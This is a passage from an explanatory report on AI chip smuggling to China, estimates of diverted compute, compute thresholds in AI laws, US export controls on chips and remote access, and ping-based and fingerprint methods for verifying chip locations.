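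The gap doesn't prove that this happened. Two countries' trade records often disagree, partly because the importer may record where goods originated while the exporter records their next stop. For example, Malaysia could have recorded a server as an export to Hong Kong, and China could later have recorded the same server as originating in Malaysia. The customs category also includes servers without restricted chips. Some of the missing servers may belong to cases that are already known, so adding the 180,000 to those cases could count some twice.

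Seizures are much smaller than the trade gap. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026. The servers' value is less than half a percent of the gap. The officers had seized another 72 servers in June.

### What the known cases establish

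The number of chips that investigators have traced to China is a minimum for the total, because some shipments go undetected and some investigations are still secret. C4ADS, for example, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchases over six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data from 2023 to 2025. It counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

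Epoch AI's figure of 282,000 H100e is a sum of allegations, and Epoch AI calls it neither a ceiling nor a floor. Two cases make up almost 90% of it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say servers worth $2.5 billion went to a front company, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth, about a fifth, as reaching China. At the same prices, $510 million corresponds to roughly 29,000 H100e.

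The other large case is Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as allegedly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none were. They could instead be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't inspect.

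American authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that some attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

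The rack in Shanghai was at a data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent it there, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. The loan filings cover only the equipment that borrowers pledged as collateral, so they don't show how many other chips the site has.

ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023. Its Californian subsidiary, now called Aivres, then exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips. These servers went first to Southeast Asia and, according to the newspaper, from there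 to China. The figures are dollar values from trade records, not counts of chips found in Chinese data centres. American officials have begun looking into Aivres, but the status of their inquiry is unclear.

Epoch AI notes that Aivres was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers, so Aivres's $5.6 billion of exports and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports may include some of the same servers. Adding the two figures could count those servers twice.

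Direct technical evidence is rarer. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300 GPUs, enough to fill four ordinary servers, in the network of state-owned China Telecom. It had scanned for Nvidia monitoring software that data-centre operators had left exposed to the internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The scan showed that restricted chips were connected to the network but not where they were, and a telecom company's network can extend beyond its home country. It also could not measure the total, because it could find only systems with exposed monitoring software.

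### Nvidia's half of one percent

Nvidia didn't deny Lava's finding, but told Tom's Hardware that diversion was insignificant, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The company didn't explain what this is a percentage of. The figure appears to count only the chips in recent prosecutions, which leaves out any diverted chips that investigators missed or haven't yet brought to court.

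The same statement mentions "tens of millions of GPUs" in approved countries, which may be the denominator. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs is 100,000, and the Supermicro case alone involves about 80,000. If court cases cover 0.5% of the GPUs but prosecutors have found only a quarter of the diverted chips, the true rate is 2%, or 400,000 chips, which is not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. Nvidia's percentage could therefore be accurate even if smuggling is on the scale that Epoch AI estimates.

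Published estimates don't support Nvidia's claim that the chips diverted to China are a drop in the bucket compared with the compute China already has. ChinaTalk's median estimate for diverted chips equals a third of the compute that China has made itself or imported legally, and Epoch AI's median equals nearly half. Because Nvidia sells far more chips than China has, a tiny share of Nvidia's sales can be a large addition to China's stock.

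## What do laws already require companies to report or license?

Laws on AI compute apply either to training runs or to chips. The European Union, California and New York each impose legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, whatever hardware they used. Chip rules apply to companies that sell, ship or operate accelerators. Most of these rules are American export controls, which apply far beyond the United States because American companies design most of the world's accelerators.

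### Thresholds for training runs

| Law | Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | January 2027 |

The chip counts assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI used a rate of about $2 per chip-hour in its cost estimate for Grok 4. At that rate, a training run at the European threshold costs about $14 million and one at the American threshold about $140 million.

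The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

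California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have started to. They must publish a report on each such model they release. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for limiting catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

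New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version aimed at models trained with more than $100 million of compute, but later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

### Counting the compute

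The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers count their compute with the same two methods that outsiders use, starting either from the chips and their running time or from the model's design and its training tokens. The guidelines accept any method if the developer believes the result is within 30% of the true figure. The count must include later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't prescribe a method.

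The method used to estimate training compute can determine whether a model is covered. The standard formula gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6% below the European threshold. The formula leaves out attention and reinforcement learning, which probably take the model above the threshold, but a developer that relied on the formula alone could conclude that the model falls below it.

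No outside body routinely checks developers' training-compute figures. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation, which must state the training compute, and can fine a developer for giving false information. California doesn't ask for a compute figure, so the attorney general would have to obtain internal records to prove that a developer had crossed the threshold. Outside estimates are too imprecise to show whether a developer near the threshold has crossed it.

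### How well does compute predict risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones.

Later models have supported this. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests with less training compute, and both models probably fall below the American threshold, as does Moonshot's Kimi K3. Models can also gain ability after training by reasoning longer before they answer, and none of the three laws counts the compute used to answer users' requests.

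A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years (range 1.3 to 3.3 years). Developers are also training larger models, and in 2025 Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 10 in 2026 to over 200 by 2030. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models and miss some capable ones trained with less compute.

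Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered much of this criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy and propose using it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer examination. The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve tens of thousands of chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Test scores and user numbers are available only after the model exists.

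Compute is also still related to ability, closely enough that Epoch AI could infer a model's compute from its test scores to within a factor of about two. The relationship is weaker for models that reason at length. Compute works tolerably well for picking out the largest developers' models, but much less well for ranking them or for finding a capable model from a developer with few chips.

The European law is closer to what Heim and Koessler propose. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. California and New York have no similar way to designate a model below 10^26 FLOP, although California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027.

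### Export licences and the chips they cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which accelerators need an export licence, mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 at 8 bits and almost the same at 16, so for chips like this the measure largely avoids the confusion over precision. But TPP doesn't always match H100 equivalents. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 at 54,000 TPP, or 3.4 times the H100's, while its 8-bit speed is only about 2.3 times the H100's. The two ratios differ because BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is disproportionately fast at 4 bits.

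The first controls, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia complied by slowing the links in the H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The density test stops sellers from evading the limit with several small, fast chips. The same rules extended licensing to 43 countries, to make it harder to send chips to China through a third country.

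Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed some applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is 36,000.

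The seller must show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers and must have the chips tested in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The notice in the Federal Register (2026) also caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Chinese buyers must screen their customers for unauthorised remote access.

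### The licences granted for China

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications for China. They covered 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, of which BIS approved more than 879,000, or 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

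The US approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal 879,000 H100s, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total legal imports by the end of 2025. But few have shipped. In May, roughly 10 companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

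Nvidia's accounts also suggest a small number. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. Even if all of that revenue came from H200s at $25,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range, Nvidia would have sold at most 96,000 chips that quarter. An analyst who added all 879,000 to China's stock would therefore greatly overestimate it.

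### The 2025 global rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with an exemption for 18 allies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It capped the chips most other countries could receive at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

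Cloud companies could have obtained general permission to build data centres around the world, but would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. They would also have had to report to BIS on how they met these conditions. The rule would also have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

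Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS withdrew it in November 2026. The caps therefore never limited any country's purchases. The older controls on China and on Chinese companies abroad remained in force throughout. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

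### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, withdrew the global rule and addresses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre where companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes can use more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power, or will be able to. A company counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

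Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips concerned. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, 334 B200s or five GB200 NVL72 racks would exceed the limit. The limit applies to the computing power that the covered companies can use, which may be only part of a data centre. BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centres" that share work, even if only software connects them.

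The limit is low for training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Even in a full year, they wouldn't quite reach the EU's threshold. A Chinese company could stay within the limit by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected providers. Chips split up this way might be enough to serve users, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model.

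The operator of a foreign data centre also needs a licence if it later begins to supply that much computing power to a Chinese company, even if the chips were sold and installed years earlier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators already doing this must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027. American operators are not exempt, so Oracle will probably need a licence to keep running its Johor cluster for ByteDance, unless ByteDance uses it only for recommendations. BIS exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, provided the company reports the arrangement.

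BIS expects a chip exporter to obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its users, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter keeps these records and gives them to BIS only on request.

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are the most detailed regular chip records these rules require, but they cover sales rather than what each company still holds.

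The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. A Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of H100s in Texas without its provider needing a licence under this rule.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation.

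BIS now argues that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, because an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many providers had understood such rentals to be legal, so a company facing a penalty has good reason to challenge BIS's reading in court.

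The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, has passed the House of Representatives but is not law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled equipment when that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The department could then regulate chip rentals directly instead of through chip shipments.

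The AI Overwatch Act is closer to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, it would have required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, so that Congress could block them with a joint resolution. The current version would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against remote access.

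Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last of the required congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. Neither had become law as of early December, but both probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. If the remote-access provisions survive, they could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority.

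### Reporting duties that lapsed or never began

For a little over a year, the United States required companies to report large stocks of chips directly. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require any company with a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own definition, a large cluster meant chips in one data centre, linked by fast connections, with a combined theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a numerical precision. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits, but about 51,000 at 8 bits.

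The order also required developers to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. In September 2024 BIS proposed making both reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule. By then only a few clusters were large enough to require reporting, but the same requirement would now cover many more, including all the recent record holders for size.

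In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it never adopted the rule. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports could have helped the government learn how much American cloud compute serves Chinese companies. The proposal would have covered data centres in the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

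### What governments know about total holdings

No government is known to have a full count of the accelerators in its own country. The American government has licence applications and will now receive monthly sales reports for five countries, but it has no comparable record of chips that stay in the United States. The largest owners are American companies, and nothing requires them to tell a federal agency how many chips they have. Licence applications also don't cover every foreign sale. In July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a licence.

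European authorities know more about data centres' electricity use than about their chips. Under EU energy law, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their power demand and energy use each year. Outsiders could use these figures to make rough estimates of chip counts, but the reports don't separate the power used by accelerators from that used by ordinary servers. The Commission can learn how much compute a developer used for a large model, but not how many chips the developer has available for other models.

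Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This may soon give the government a better picture of the country's chip stock. China's government reportedly has a national total, but the published figure is too vague to convert reliably into a number of chips.

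Securities law has so far produced better public evidence than AI law. Nvidia has to publish its revenue, and Anthropic had to describe its computing contracts before it could sell shares.

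## Can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man on charges of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Such documents show only where a server is supposed to go. To find out where it went, someone has to visit the data centre or get evidence from the chip itself, for example by timing its reply to a message.

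### Timing the reply

Ping-based location verification uses trusted servers in known places and a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that replied.
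4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The number changes each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that the server also has to know which chip is answering, because otherwise an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy behind to reply.

The distance limit is:

maximum distance = (round-trip time − signing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

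Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the signing time is negligible, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A more cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

Real connections are slower than this, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Suppose a chip is 500 km away, the cable is 750 km long and the equipment adds 2 milliseconds. The reply takes 9.5 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 950 km of the server. Such delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. An owner can also slow a reply down on purpose, but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a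 chip that is near or far.

### Where the servers have to be

Johor, the Malaysian state where Oracle runs its cluster for ByteDance, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. If a chip sold to a data centre in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or mainland China, because a reply over fibre from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km from Singapore, would take at least 19 milliseconds. The chip could still be in Singapore or Indonesia. A server in Los Angeles could not rule out China, because a reply from Johor would take at least 140 milliseconds, and a reply from Shanghai could arrive sooner.

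Near the border of a restricted country, even a local server may not be enough to show which side a chip is on. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. Signing and network delays could easily exceed that. More servers help, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of every one.

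Many smuggling routes are long enough for a rough location to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. All of Russia is over 3,000 km from Mumbai, so once the chips were in Russia, none could have replied to a server in Mumbai within 30 milliseconds.

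Satellite positioning is more precise than pings but less suitable. GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts the lower precision of pings because they are harder to falsify and still precise enough for export controls.

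### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares the available methods for checking a chip's location by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | Evidence of location | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
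| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the owner's hardware | No |
| Satellite positioning | The chip's position relative to satellites | No |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects to | No |
| Pings | Reply times to trusted servers | Yes |

All five methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Video, for example, is cheaper than an in-person visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

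CSET then simulated over 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Because each scenario is a set of assumptions rather than an observation, the result shows only that pings' advantage doesn't depend on any one choice of assumptions within the range CSET tried.

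Pings can be cheaper than inspections. Suppose, using invented figures for inspections, that a million exported chips are spread across 200 sites and that inspecting a site costs $10,000. One round of inspections would cost $2 million, and monthly rounds would cost $24 million a year. Transformer cites research suggesting that the firmware update needed for pings might cost less than $1 million to roll out. After that, repeating the check costs very little. But at $25,000 a chip, a year of monthly inspections would still cost only about 0.1% of the chips' value, so governments could afford both methods.

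CSET recommends using both, with inspections mainly to follow up on suspicious results. It would initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria. IAPS also suggests starting with pings, then sending inspectors or asking for video if something looks wrong.

### What inspectors can miss

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that smugglers can also get past physical inspections by showing inspectors replica servers that don't work and sending the real chips elsewhere. Inspectors are harder to fool if they test the hardware or check its identity cryptographically instead of only counting servers.

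Inspectors also need access to every site. In November 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But The Korea Times reported that in December he told the Senate some inspections had been blocked, so inspectors may have counted only the GPUs at the sites they could enter.

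### Silent chips, stolen keys and unknown tenants

The new owner of a diverted chip can hide its location without faking one, by keeping the chip from replying to pings. Honest owners' chips may also fail to reply because they are in transit, in a warehouse, under repair or in a data centre that its operator keeps offline for security. Pings therefore give investigators leads but don't prove smuggling.

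Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters that BIS has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Pings would let BIS set aside the chips that are very likely still where they should be. Suppose smugglers have diverted 2% of a million exported chips, and none of the diverted chips reply. If 5% of the other chips also fail to reply, investigators have a list of 69,000 chips, of which 20,000 are diverted and 49,000 are not. A chip picked at random from this list has a 29% chance of being diverted, compared with 2% for one picked from all exports.

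Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. This makes removing a few of them harder to hide. But it doesn't show where the systems are, so the checks will still pass if smugglers move the whole group.

Pings also work only if the chip's key stays secret. Nvidia's confidential computing system protects the key, but Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia didn't design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. A well-equipped attacker might extract a key and have another machine answer in the chip's place. That takes more skill than falsifying shipping documents, so pings could still make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise expects such costs to deter some smugglers, but says nobody can know how many.

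Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting a chip. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American firm or helping to train a model for a middleman linked to China. Rentals may matter more than smuggling, since ChinaTalk's median estimate for rentals is more than twice its median estimate for smuggling.

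### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead of a stored key. No two GPUs are exactly alike, even within the same model. In their test program, different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

An owner could record a single fingerprint and send it again after moving the chip. To prevent this, the program takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which parts join the race and how long each waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and a server would later choose one of those seeds that it hadn't used before.

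In small tests, Tee and Happel rented time on 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and two as later checks. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two checks, accuracy rose to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

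That interval still allows for an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 errors in a round of checks on a million chips. Close matches would also be more common among a million chips than among 24. If each check targets a specific chip, the server can avoid part of this problem by comparing the reply only with that chip's record, but it still needs a rule for how close the match must be. Tee and Happel say further tests are needed to show whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same when the chip gets hotter, moves to another site or restarts.

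The program's running time is a bigger problem for checking location. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the signal delays that matter are a few milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the difference would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of about 2,900 km. The server would need to know the running time far more precisely to tell Malaysia from China. Tee and Happel also say more research must establish that nobody can speed up the program or simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

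The fingerprinting program runs on existing GPUs without changes to the hardware. But the millions of chips already in use have no registered fingerprints, so someone would have to record each chip's fingerprint while the chip was in a known place.

### What Nvidia's own tool can prove

When Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service in 2025, it described the service as opt-in software that customers install themselves, mainly to find faults and keep GPUs busy. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs considered it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

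Nvidia has since put more pressure on customers to join. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

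Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement will raise the number, but Nvidia hasn't given a start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't said how it will enforce the rule or penalise companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

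In its May 2026 technical description, Nvidia explains that a small open-source program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read the server's settings but not change them. Every day, or on request, the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the results with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's service compares these measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or fail.

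For a Blackwell GPU, a pass is good evidence that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware was connected to the service at that time. The tool doesn't offer this check for the older Hopper GPUs, which made up more than half of those shipments.

The evidence about location is less clear. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says the tool will provide location information for US government audits. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites an earlier Reuters report that Nvidia had built a feature that estimates which country a chip is in from how quickly it replies to Nvidia's servers. But the May description doesn't mention such a check, only that customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify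 locations during audits.

An auditor can use a chip's reply times to set an upper limit on how far away it is. A location that the operator enters is only a declaration, however securely the chip proves its identity.

The tool would be most useful to an auditor who also had Nvidia's sales records. A neocloud that bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 8,000 would have to account for the other 2,000. But the auditor would be relying on a service run by Nvidia, which sold the chips. The new requirement also doesn't cover universities or other businesses that run their own servers.

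### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can set conditions for its own customers, but other chip designers are free to do less. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement for exporters of advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored the House version. The bill covers chips under export classification 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090.

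CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists several mechanisms that could meet the requirement, including export certificates, software that authenticates chips and periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Calling the bill a mandate for trackers on chips is misleading. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies could choose physical checks instead of software. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that option would accommodate data centres deliberately kept disconnected from the internet.

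As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. If that deadline survives and the bill becomes law by the end of December 2026, exporters would have to comply by about the end of June 2027. The mechanism has to be in place before a chip leaves the country, so the requirement would do little about chips that smugglers have already diverted.

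The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. After the 3 December agreement to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported that the text had changed little and that Congress could release it within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it.

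### The dispute over tracking

Critics doubt that tracking would work on a large scale. In May 2025, Tech Policy Press argued that following chips in real time would require vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive checks. This objection applies more strongly to continuous tracking than to occasional pings, which need only servers in suitable places and an approximate location.

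Nvidia's own work is also evidence that software checks are technically possible. The CAIS Action Fund says Nvidia agrees it can implement them, and Transformer reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already collect the necessary data. The feature Reuters described is better evidence than either statement. Nvidia still resisted endorsing the Act.

Smugglers may be able to defeat a location check even if it can be installed on many chips. The CAIS Action Fund goes too far in calling ping-based verification "proven technology", since attacks on chip keys are possible. CSET considers it the best available option but says it has serious limitations.

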